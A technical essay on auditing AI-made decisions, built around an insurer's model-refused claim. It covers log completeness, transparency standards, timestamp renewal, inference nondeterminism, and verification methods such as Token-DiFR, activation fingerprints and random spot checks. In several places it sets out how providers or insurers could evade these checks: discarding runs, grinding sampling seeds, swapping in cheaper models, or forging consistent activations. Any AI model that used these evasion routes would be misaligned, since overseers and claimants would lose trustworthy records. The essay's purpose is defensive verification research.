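The proofs so far cover only entries that the insurer put into the log. If it ran the kitchen claim three times and logged only the last run, the tree would still be valid. Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, so ensuring that a log is complete is harder than protecting it against later changes. The available methods all depend on someone other than the insurer knowing that the event took place.

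*Sequence numbers* take the least work. If a log has entries 499 and 501 but no 500, an entry is missing. But if the insurer's own software numbers entries as it writes them, an unlogged run gets no number and leaves no gap. Someone else has to assign the number, before anyone knows how the run will turn out. The model's provider could number all of the insurer's requests and sign each number together with the reply. If the three runs received the numbers 50,001 to 50,003 and the insurer could produce only the last, the regulator would know that two were missing, though not what they contained. The insurer could get around this by opening a second account under another name.

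*Receipts held by users* can reveal a missing event that involved somebody outside the company. The insurer's system would give each claimant a signed receipt, for which she could later demand an inclusion proof. Not everyone has to check. If the insurer leaves out m entries and each affected person checks with probability p, nobody notices with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 1 per cent, an insurer that omits 300 refusals has about a 95 per cent chance of being caught, and one that omits a single refusal has a 1 per cent chance. A claimant with a dispute is much more likely to check than most, however. Receipts can't reveal the two discarded runs, because nobody outside the insurer holds a receipt for them.

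*Billing* covers those runs. Providers usually charge by the token, so they count what each customer uses. If the March invoice covers 41,203 requests and the log contains 41,180, the insurer has to explain the other 23. Innocent causes are common, such as the software resending a request that timed out. This is another reason to write an entry before each call and not only after a successful one. An insurer that runs a model on its own machines receives no such invoice. Matching totals also would not expose an insurer that replaced an awkward entry with an invented one.

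The closest equivalent to the browser's check would be a rule that a refusal has no effect without a log entry. A law or the insurance policy could make a refusal letter valid only with a receipt from an outside log, and otherwise require the insurer to treat the claim as still open. The insurer would then lose money by failing to log a refusal. The rule would not expose the discarded runs, because the insurer could comply by logging only the run it used. To compare refusal rates, a regulator would also need log entries for paid claims.

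A combination of these methods is much harder to evade than any one alone. To hide the two extra runs from a regulator who uses all four, the insurer would need the provider's help or a secret way of running the model. Calling the log complete would still be misleading without saying which outside records it was compared with.

### SCITT and the claim of "provably complete" trails

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a general design for logs run by someone other than the author of the entries. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes this design, called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. The final version came out in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a "Proposed Standard", the first level of the IETF's standards track.

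In SCITT, an *issuer*, such as a software company, signs a statement about a product and sends it to a *transparency service*. The service checks the statement against its *registration policy* (the rules for what it accepts), adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed proof that the statement is in the log, and anyone with the statement and the receipt can check both.

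Birkholz and colleagues wrote the design for software supply chains, but the service doesn't have to interpret the statements it records, so a statement could also be a log entry about a refused insurance claim. According to Microsoft, registration policies can enforce a format and restrict who may submit statements. A service for insurers could therefore reject any entry about a refused claim that lacks a hash of the input, though it could not verify that the hash was correct.

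*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes applying SCITT and related IETF work to the decisions of AI systems. It defines no new cryptography. One of its three layers protects the entries, another records what the system decided and from which inputs, and the last lets different organisations establish who was responsible for what. To guard against a transparency service that rewrites its own log, Kamimura suggests publishing roots at regular intervals on a public blockchain, with a timestamping service or in Certificate Transparency logs.

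The introduction promises audit trails that are "tamper-evident and provably complete". Kamimura rightly points out that many logs can show that their entries are unchanged but can't show that none are missing. The proposed solution combines inclusion proofs, consistency proofs, published roots and sequential identifiers.

A log can pass every check even if some runs were never submitted to it. Suppose the insurer runs the kitchen claim three times, discards two results and submits one signed record to the transparency service. The inclusion proof for that record is valid, the consistency proofs are valid because the insurer has removed nothing from the log, and the published roots match. If the insurer's software numbers records as it submits them, the numbers have no gap either.

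Kamimura also offers UUID version 7 identifiers as an alternative to sequence numbers for finding gaps. These identifiers combine the time in milliseconds with random digits. They put records in order but aren't consecutive, so a missing one leaves no visible gap.

The claim holds in a narrower sense. A signed root normally comes with the number of entries. An auditor who downloads that many entries and recomputes the same root knows that the insurer has handed over everything that was in the log when the root was signed, rather than a favourable selection. VAP can therefore prove that a copy of the log is complete, but checking whether anything was left out of the log itself requires the outside evidence described above, such as receipts and invoices, and VAP does not require any of it. SCITT has the same limit. Birkholz and colleagues list a complete history of statements among the things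 users could confirm, but in their summary they promise only proof that statements were recorded and checked when the issuer registered them.

VAP is also an *individual draft*, not a standard. Anyone may submit such a document to the IETF for discussion, and this one will expire on 22 January 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. Kamimura presents it as a way to find out whether the IETF should work on the subject. A company that advertises "IETF-compliant" AI logs on this basis would be claiming an approval that doesn't exist. The draft also wrongly lists tamper-evident storage among the requirements of Article 12 of the EU's AI Act and gives an outdated starting date for that article.

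### Keeping a log credible as its algorithms age

A dispute over a life insurance policy can begin decades after the decision. By then, someone may have broken the algorithms that protected the log. Many signatures in use today rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could compute the secret key from the public one. Someone with such a computer could then sign a false root in 2046 and date it March 2026.

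This differs from the danger to encrypted messages, which an eavesdropper can copy now and decrypt later. A root that the regulator received in 2026, or that a newspaper printed, remains good evidence even if every signature scheme of 2026 is broken, because the proof of its age doesn't depend on a signature. If the only proof of a root's age is an old signed timestamp, nobody could tell the genuine timestamp from a forgery once its signature scheme is broken.

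The usual remedy is to *renew the timestamp* while the old one is still trustworthy. Suppose the first timestamp dates from 2026 and uses an old signature scheme, and the second dates from 2031 and uses a newer one:

T₁ = Sign_old(H_old(data), 2026)

T₂ = Sign_new(H_new(data, T₁), 2031)

In 2046, a verifier first checks T₂, whose scheme is still secure, to establish that T₁ existed in 2031. If nobody could forge the old signatures in 2031, T₁ must be genuine, so the data existed in 2026. The argument fails if the renewal comes after the old scheme is broken, so the keeper has to renew before anyone knows exactly when that will happen.

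The second formula covers the data again, as well as the old hash. If H_old becomes weak, a forger might find a different document with the same old hash, and a new timestamp on that hash would protect both documents. The keeper therefore needs the original entries, not just a list of roots, to renew their protection.

*Hash-based signatures* are a good choice for signing the root. In a simple version, which goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, the signer creates 256 pairs of secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a 256-bit hash, she reveals the left number of a pair where the corresponding bit is 0 and the right number where it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. To forge a signature on another message, an attacker would have to find an input that produces a given hash. Each set of pairs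 is safe for only one signature, but a Merkle tree can gather many sets under one public root.

SLH-DSA is a much-improved descendant of this idea. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, released it as one of its first three post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Each signature is at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA, another of the three. That size would burden a busy website, but a log that signs one root an hour would need only about 190 kilobytes a day. The log already depends on a secure hash function, so a hash-based signature doesn't make it depend on a second mathematical problem that somebody might solve.

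That advantage became more relevant in late 2026. ML-DSA relies on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems that scales far better than earlier attacks. A group of cryptographers examined the results in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that, against ML-DSA at its actual size, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to succeed. The speed-up appears as one dimension of the problem grows, but the standards fix that dimension at 256. CIRG expects the attack to improve, however, and leaves open whether improvements will make the standards easier to break.

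Officials reached similar conclusions about the published work. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw no real threat to the lattice standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster, starting with high-risk systems.

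A separate discovery is harder to assess because its details are secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptographic systems now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was valid and unrelated to the lattice results. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

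An insurer therefore can't know whether the discovery affects the signatures on its log. Waiting for details would be a mistake, because renewal works only if it happens before the old scheme fails, and adding a new timestamp to each published root takes almost no work. The lattice results are a poor reason to delay moving to post-quantum signatures because, as CIRG points out, a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs could break the older systems.

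CIRG also encourages *hybrids*, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. The insurer could sign each root with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and tell verifiers to require both signatures. A forger would have to break both schemes. Kamimura recommends considering post-quantum signatures for records that must last decades. However, the identifiers listed for use with SCITT's message format are all for versions of ML-DSA, so a profile based on that list alone would lack the protection of combining different mathematics.

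Both CIRG and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advise organisations to be ready to replace algorithms quickly. For a log, this means naming the hash function and signature scheme in every signed root, so that the insurer can change them without making older entries unreadable. It also means keeping old public keys and verification software, because a verifier in 2046 will need the 2026 public key to check a 2026 signature, even if nobody has broken the signature scheme.

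## Checking an output by running the model again

If the log entry for the kitchen claim is complete, a verifier can test it by *replay*, which means running the recorded input through the model again and comparing the result with the recorded output. Unlike most software, a language model on a shared server can answer the same request differently even when nobody has changed anything, so a verifier who required an exact match would accuse honest providers of keeping false records.

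### Why honest replays differ

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it rounds 1004 to 1000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1008 to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He, gives the example of eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different answers.

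A model's sums run on graphics processors (GPUs) in small programs called *kernels*, which split a long sum among many cores and then combine the parts. Replies vary mainly because kernels split their sums differently for small and large *batches*. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how many other people are using the server. The logits for the kitchen claim therefore depended slightly on how busy the provider was at 10:14 on 9 March. Many engineers thought that replies varied because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the kernels that produce replies don't have this problem, and repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results.

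To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times. Even with greedy decoding, the model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight had "New York City".

A small numerical difference can change a model's answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or about one in forty.

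In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a reply changes after one different token. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched after it. A single rounding difference can change most of the text, so comparing two whole replies is a poor test of honesty.

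### Making a server repeat itself

One solution is to use *batch-invariant kernels*, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. For multiplications, Thinking Machines Lab used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20 per cent. Attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens, was harder. Standard kernels set the number of pieces the work is split into, so a text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

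With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds with the kernels and 26 seconds without them. A better attention kernel reduced the 55 seconds to 42.

Two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes based on this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's mode builds on the lab's kernels. These modes can be slow. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second in bulk work. In another test, only one of eleven requests running together needed to be reproducible, but all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56 per cent. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token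 as usual.

Later designs add much less overhead. The LLM-42 system generates tokens at full speed, then rechecks them in groups of a fixed size and redoes any that differ. It rechecks only the requests that ask for this, and in the test with eleven requests, total output fell by about 2 per cent. *BlockLock* (2026) also protects individual requests, by fixing the shape of the batch they run in. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel, which reduces the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead. A provider can therefore no longer say that reproducible replies are too expensive, especially for the small share of requests that decide somebody's claim.

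These methods guarantee the same result only on the same kind of hardware with the same software. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper by a company that sells verifiable inference, reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs matched bit for bit. Logits from an H100 and the older A100 differed by about one part in ten million. Even that difference can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied, so the paper recommends that verifiers use the same type of GPU. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) presents a method that reduces rounding error by storing weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which requires more computation.

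The software also has to stay exactly the same. Xin and colleagues' guarantee holds only while the provider keeps the same fixed values, which it tunes for each kind of traffic. A log entry that gives only the serving program's version number would not show a change in those values. New kernels can also make results depend on the batch again. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, found this dependence in 19 of 83 released kernels written by AI agents.

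### Token-DiFR

If the provider didn't use deterministic kernels in March, or the regulator has different GPUs, the verifier needs a check that tolerates rounding differences but still detects cheating. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues propose such a check, Token-DiFR, which relies on the sampling seed.

The sampling method described earlier, known as *Gumbel-Max*, picks the token with the largest sum of logit and noise, ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. A verifier with the seed can generate exactly the same noise, so any disagreement about a token must come from the logits. The logits from an honest run differ only slightly from the verifier's. The check has four steps.

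1. The verifier joins the recorded prompt and the recorded reply into one sequence.
2. It runs the model over this sequence once, which gives the logits at every position in the reply.
3. It generates the noise from the seed and calculates the total for every possible token at each position.
4. At each position, it subtracts the total of the recorded token from the largest total.

If c is the recorded token, the score at that position is

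maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

The score is zero if the verifier would have picked the same token. Otherwise, it measures how far the recorded token fell short of the verifier's choice. The verifier doesn't generate its own reply, so a disagreement at one position doesn't affect later ones. The single pass is also quick because a model can process existing text in parallel, typically three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

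Consider the token after "Decision:" again, at temperature 1. The logits for "refuse" and "pay" are still 2.0 and 1.6, and "refer" is now a third possible token.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 2.00 | 0.11 | 2.11 |
| pay | 1.60 | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| refer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The verifier would pick "refuse". If the record contains "pay", the score is only 0.01, and a little numerical noise on the provider's server could have put "pay" ahead. If the record contains "refer", the score is 1.41, which rounding rarely produces.

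Because of the near tie, the check would accept either "refuse" or "pay" at this position, the two results the claimant and the insurer are arguing about. A dishonest provider could choose between them without raising suspicion. Near ties are uncommon, but the verifier should look at the totals for the deciding word as well as the average score. With deterministic kernels and matching hardware, only one of the two words would pass.

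### How much text the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They gave each model 2,000 prompts and collected replies of up to 512 tokens. In some runs, they ran the model honestly but used different GPUs or serving software. In others, they deliberately introduced a fault, such as the wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or *4-bit quantization*, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

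In most of the honest runs, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The lowest figure was 95 per cent, for the largest model on different serving software. A high match rate is limited evidence of an honest run, because a model is often nearly certain of the next token whatever the noise. Runs with the wrong seed still matched on 76 to 85 per cent of tokens, and runs with 4-bit models matched on 92 or 93 per cent. The size of the gaps is therefore better evidence than the number of matches.

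The main measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit quantization, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler faults took more tokens to detect. Many servers cache intermediate results for earlier tokens, and detecting 8-bit compression of this cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

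The change in temperature was hardest to detect on the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the honest runs came from two types of GPU, differences between the GPUs hid the effect, and the AUC was only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens. When the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

For the regulator who suspects a switch to a cheaper model, thirty refusals of 300 tokens each would provide 9,000 tokens, plenty to reveal a heavily compressed model. The kitchen claimant has only one refusal. If it is 300 tokens long, it might expose 4-bit quantization but probably not a compressed cache. Even the quantization might be missed, because Karvonen and colleagues drew their batches at random from many replies, and tokens from a single reply may be less informative.

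A single large gap doesn't prove forgery either. On Llama 3.1 8B, about one honest token in a thousand had a gap above 0.12, and about one in ten thousand had a gap above 1.93. A gap of 1.41 lies between those figures, so if large gaps occur independently, between 3 and 26 per cent of honest 300-token replies would contain one that big. The gap would be a good reason to investigate the word "refer" in the record, but weak evidence of forgery on its own.

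### Who chooses the seed

A verifier without the seed can still calculate how likely the model was to produce each token and average the results, a measure known as *cross-entropy*. Detecting faults such as quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as much text. A provider can also easily fool the measure. A 4-bit model tends to produce slightly less likely tokens than the original, but the provider can lower the temperature until the average matches the original's. When Karvonen and colleagues tested this, cross-entropy detected the fault little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

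The seed gives this protection only if neither the provider nor the insurer can choose it to suit themselves. In the earlier example with two possible tokens, "pay" had a 40 per cent chance and "refuse" 60 per cent. Anyone who tried ten seeds would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding one that gave the answer they wanted. The resulting record would pass Token-DiFR, because the model does produce that answer with that seed.

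*Sable* (2026) describes a way to prove a model's computation that prevents the provider from doing this. The seed is a hash of several items, including a random value from the client, the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the decoding settings, so the provider can't choose the seed once the client has sent the random value. For the kitchen claim, though, the client is the insurer, which could keep sending new random values until the model refused the claim. The value should come from the claimant or from a public source that the insurer can't influence.

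Greedy decoding needs no seed, so anyone can already test companies that host open-weight models. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three hosts' replies differed more. Two of these hosts, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template for preparing prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. A large difference therefore shows that a host isn't running what the verifier expected, but not that it is cheating.

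A dishonest host could run the full model for greedy requests and one that takes less compute to run for everything else. Greedy tests also may not be available for every model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that customers may not be able to set the temperature on some leading models.

### Fingerprints of a model's activations

A token contains little information about the calculation that produced it, since many slightly different calculations lead to the same token. Activations contain much more, and they differ between models even where the tokens agree. The provider could save them during the original run so that a verifier could compare them with the activations from its own run. But even for a small model like Llama 3.1 8B, the final layer alone produces 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes, for each token. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, estimate that storing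 these activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens to the 70-billion-weight version would take 6.7 terabytes.

TOPLOC therefore saves only the 128 largest activations in the final layer, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least. The provider finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, so a verifier can put in a position and get back the value. This takes less space than storing each value with its position, which would take six bytes per pair. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, so a 300-token refusal would need less than 3 kilobytes.

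To check the fingerprint, the verifier runs the model over the prompt and reply in one pass and compares the largest activations with the stored ones. Computers store each activation as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and further digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or the remaining digits are too far apart. In tests without tampering, no more than 28 exponents differed across different GPUs and attention kernels. When Ong and colleagues secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. The check would probably also detect an undisclosed instruction to look for reasons to refuse, although Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt or a model are much harder to detect. The method also cannot reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculations unless the verifier has the same hardware and software.

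Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, multiplies the list of activations, a, by a random matrix P, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful. The provider stores the result, f = Pa. The verifier calculates its own version with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two. This works because random projections roughly preserve distances, so activations that were far apart usually stay far apart. The method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. To detect the compressed cache equally well on Llama 3.1 8B, it needed about 0.3 bytes per token, compared with 0.6 for TOPLOC. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with different GPUs, the figures rose to 7.25 and 32 bytes per token.

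*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for users who can't run the large model. The provider passes the model's activations through a small extra network and returns the result, which is about 4 kilobytes per query, though Ong and colleagues put it at 20 kilobytes per token. The user feeds this result to another small network, which must answer a question about the prompt, such as which words it contains. The two networks learned this task from the approved model's activations, so they should fail on another model's. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second.

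In the first version, a provider could search for numbers that gave the right answer without running any language model, and this attack succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore added a secret that the provider doesn't know, which requires a trusted third party to train the networks and issue the secrets. On average, the protocol wrongly flagged an honest provider in 3.49 per cent of queries and accepted a substitute model in under 3 per cent. Combining 30 queries makes either mistake very unlikely, but a single refusal comes from only one query. In the basic design, the fingerprint also depends only on the prompt, so it can't show which model wrote the reply.

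Karvonen and colleagues raise a more general objection to fingerprints of activations. Suppose an employee at the insurer typed the refusal, and a dishonest provider then ran the approved model over the prompt and the typed text. The activations would be genuine, and the fingerprint would match. A match therefore proves that someone could reconstruct the activations by running the named model on the text, but not that the model generated the text.

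How much this matters depends on the motive for cheating. If a provider only wants to save money, the trick saves some but not all of the computation, because the provider still has to run the full model over the text, though reading a finished text is several times faster than generating one. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could let a small model write the reply and use the large one only for the fingerprint. If the provider wants to disguise a human decision, the extra computation is a trivial expense.

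Token-DiFR is better at catching a typed refusal, which would contain words that the sampler wouldn't have picked with the recorded seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it together with Activation-DiFR when the stakes are high. Token-DiFR checks the choice of words, while Activation-DiFR is more sensitive to small changes in the model.

### Tests that need only the replies

Some tests treat the provider's service as a black box and compare its replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. These tests need no seed or fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues discuss two examples from 2025.

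In *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao and colleagues, the tester collects many replies to the same prompts from the service and from the trusted copy. The test measures how similar the replies are, for instance by counting the character positions where two texts differ. If replies from the service resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the trusted copy, the two sources probably use different models or settings.

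Zhu and colleagues' *rank-based uniformity test* takes one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It ranks the service's reply among the others by how likely it is under the trusted model. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its replies land near the bottom too often, the service differs from the trusted copy. Zhu and colleagues found that the test couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit versions of models from the originals.

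Both tests measure a service's *distribution*, the range of replies it gives and how often it gives each one, so they can't settle an argument about a single reply. If the approved model refuses the kitchen claim 60 per cent of the time and pays it 40 per cent of the time, both answers are consistent with that model. The refusal could rank first or last among 101 replies even if nothing was wrong. Like any other test run in November, these two would also be weak evidence about what the service did in March.

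A regulator could still use these tests to monitor a service, for example by sending disguised claims every week. The rank-based test should also work on old logs, because it needs only one reply to each prompt. With the insurer's log entries from the winter and a trusted copy of the approved model, the regulator could look for the week when the rankings changed. That might show that a cheaper model was in use in March, which would help the claimant, but it wouldn't show which model handled her claim.

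### Who could run the replay

Token-DiFR, TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR all require the verifier to run the original model on the original input, which takes the weights, the full context and usually the seed. No single party in the kitchen dispute is likely to have all of these.

The verifier needs the exact tokens from the provider's log, because even a different prompt template can make a genuine reply look wrong. Whoever runs the check also sees the claimant's documents.

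The seed is available only if the software recorded it. Some providers also use *speculative decoding*, in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a version of Token-DiFR for this method but haven't tested it. The verifier would need both models and a record of whether the large model accepted each proposed token or replaced it.

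Checking an agent requires more records. If the insurer's agent consulted a weather service in March, calling the service again in November could return different data. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore records the replies from outside services and reuses them, so that the verifier can check each call to the model separately. It reports how often the model's replayed actions match the originals, but doesn't promise an exact copy. It did get exact replays from a model on a local machine that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. A small insurer that runs its own model this way may not need special kernels.

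The weights are the biggest obstacle. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but for a closed model there are three realistic arrangements. The provider could run the replay itself, which is simple but lets a party under suspicion control the test. The provider could also run it while an inspector watches and compares a hash of the loaded weights with the commitment from January. Or an independent laboratory could hold a copy of the weights, which the provider may resist because a leak would expose its most valuable asset.

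In each case, someone has to keep the weights after the provider retires the model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and is cheap to store. Keeping the right GPUs and software working for years is harder. Token-DiFR can work on newer hardware, but the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that it would then miss some small changes.

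## Random spot checks of committed computations

A replay requires the whole model, and most verifiers have neither the weights nor the hardware. They could instead check a small random part of the provider's work, as tax inspectors do when they ask a company for a few invoices out of thousands. The company has to keep every invoice in order because it doesn't know which ones the inspector will want.

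In *commit-then-sample*, the provider stores the activations and logits that a language model computes while producing a reply, and publishes a commitment to them, usually the root of a Merkle tree. The verifier then chooses a few positions at random. The provider *opens* them by revealing the numbers there and the hashes that connect them to the root, and the verifier redoes that part of the calculation.

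### Why the commitment has to come first

The provider has to commit to all the activations before it knows which ones the regulator will check. Without a commitment, a provider that used a cheaper model for the March refusal could run the approved model now and copy out whichever activation the regulator asked for. If the provider knew the positions when it committed, it could compute those few activations with the approved model and fill in the rest from the cheaper one.

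In SVIP, the scheme described earlier in which a user checks a small fingerprint of the activations, a provider could serve the customer from one model and produce the fingerprint with another. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider publishes a Merkle root with the reply, before the verifier asks to see anything. The entries under the root include hashes of the input and output, so the provider can't switch runs once it learns which positions the verifier wants.

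The provider must also have no control over which positions are checked. Deriving them from a hash of the commitment would save a round of messages. Even though nobody can predict the hash, a dishonest provider could change one unimportant number, recompute the root, see which positions result, and repeat this until the check misses everything the provider wants to hide. If the check catches cheating 95 per cent of the time, this takes 20 attempts on average. Anchuri and colleagues leave making their scheme secure without the extra messages as an open problem, partly because the scheme's chance of missing a cheat is not negligible. For an insurer's claims, the regulator could choose the positions, or they could come from a public random number that appears after the commitment.

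### How many checks are enough

The arithmetic is the same as for claimants who check their receipts. If a share f of the items is bad, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1 per cent and n at 300, this comes to about 95 per cent. The total number of items hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for 40 million items as for 40,000. But the rarer the bad items are, the more checks a verifier needs to reach 95 per cent. It takes roughly 3/f checks, which is 30 if a tenth of the items are bad and 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

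The formula assumes that a check always recognises a bad item. If it does so only with probability d, f·d replaces f. A verifier whose check catches 1 per cent of bad items needs about 3,000 checks to expose a provider that cheats on a tenth of all items.

### Sampling among replies and inside one reply

The items can be whole replies or the steps that produced a single reply. Suppose the regulator fully checks 300 of the 41,203 requests on the insurer's March invoice and finds nothing wrong. It can then be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the replies were bad. That would largely settle its suspicion that a cheaper model replaced the approved one, because such a swap would affect many replies. But 1 per cent is 412 replies, and the kitchen refusal could be one of them, since there was only a 0.7 per cent chance that it was among the 300 checked.

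The claimant needs the computation behind her own refusal checked. She can identify it, so only the steps within it need to be chosen at random. These checks are more likely to find a problem when more of the steps are wrong. If the provider used a different model, nearly every step will disagree with the approved weights, and a handful of checks will reveal it. If the provider used the approved model but changed one number near the end, nearly every step will be correct, and a handful of checks will probably miss the change.

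*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) gives figures for a model with 70 billion weights. The provider divides one run into 163 chunks, commits to the activations at every boundary, and proves the arithmetic in two fixed chunks and three random ones. If one of the other 161 chunks is bad, the chance that the random choices include it is 3/161, or just under 2 per cent. If half are bad, the chance of choosing at least one rises to 88 per cent.

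The verifier can also ask for more chunks later, up to all of them, and the provider has to answer from the same commitments. This would suit an insurer, because the provider could routinely prove a few chunks of every reply and prove the rest only when a claimant complains, as long as it still had the data eight months later.

### A random path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues propose a scheme that samples individual neurons, the smallest units of a neural network. Each neuron multiplies the activations of neurons in the previous layer by weights and adds up the results.

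1. When training ends, someone publishes a correct commitment to the model's weights.
2. The provider runs the model on the customer's input. It sends back the output and the Merkle root of all the activations.
3. The verifier sends a random number. This fixes a path that starts at one neuron in the output layer, continues to one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. For each neuron on the path, the provider opens its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
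5. The verifier recalculates each activation on the path and accepts the output if all of them match.

The calculation for neuron j is

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · aᵢ)

where the aᵢ are the activations feeding into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights, and φ is a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose three neurons with activations 2, 1 and 3 feed into neuron j with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2. The sum is 0.6, which φ leaves unchanged. If the provider committed to 0.9, the check fails.

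Anchuri and colleagues found that two models typically differ only in their later layers. A path always includes those layers, and it ends at the input, which the provider can't change. They also considered checking neurons scattered across the network, which would be simpler, but a check in an early layer would probably pass even if the output were false.

On a computer with one consumer graphics card, the scheme took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations of Llama-2-7B and 12.44 milliseconds for verification. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes. On the same computer, zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system that proves every step, took 388.3 seconds to make a proof, but its proofs are smaller, at 183 kilobytes. The test used a text of 64 tokens, so committing to a long claim file would take longer.

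The check adds only those few milliseconds, but it gives the customer a much weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call *other-model soundness*. It should expose a provider that runs a noticeably different model and commits to that model's genuine activations. As evidence, they compared models' activations and found that those of Llama-2-7B and its chat version differed measurably in every block of the network, even though the two models have very similar weights. In another test, a forger who knew all the weights tried to reconstruct the activations, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to the genuine values.

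These experiments are only indirect evidence of how well the verifier would catch forgeries, because they measured the distance from the approved model's own activations, which the verifier doesn't have. The verifier can check only whether the committed numbers are consistent with each other, so a forger needs only consistent numbers, which may be easier to produce than genuine ones. The experiments didn't measure how often the verifier would catch a forger who aimed for consistency.

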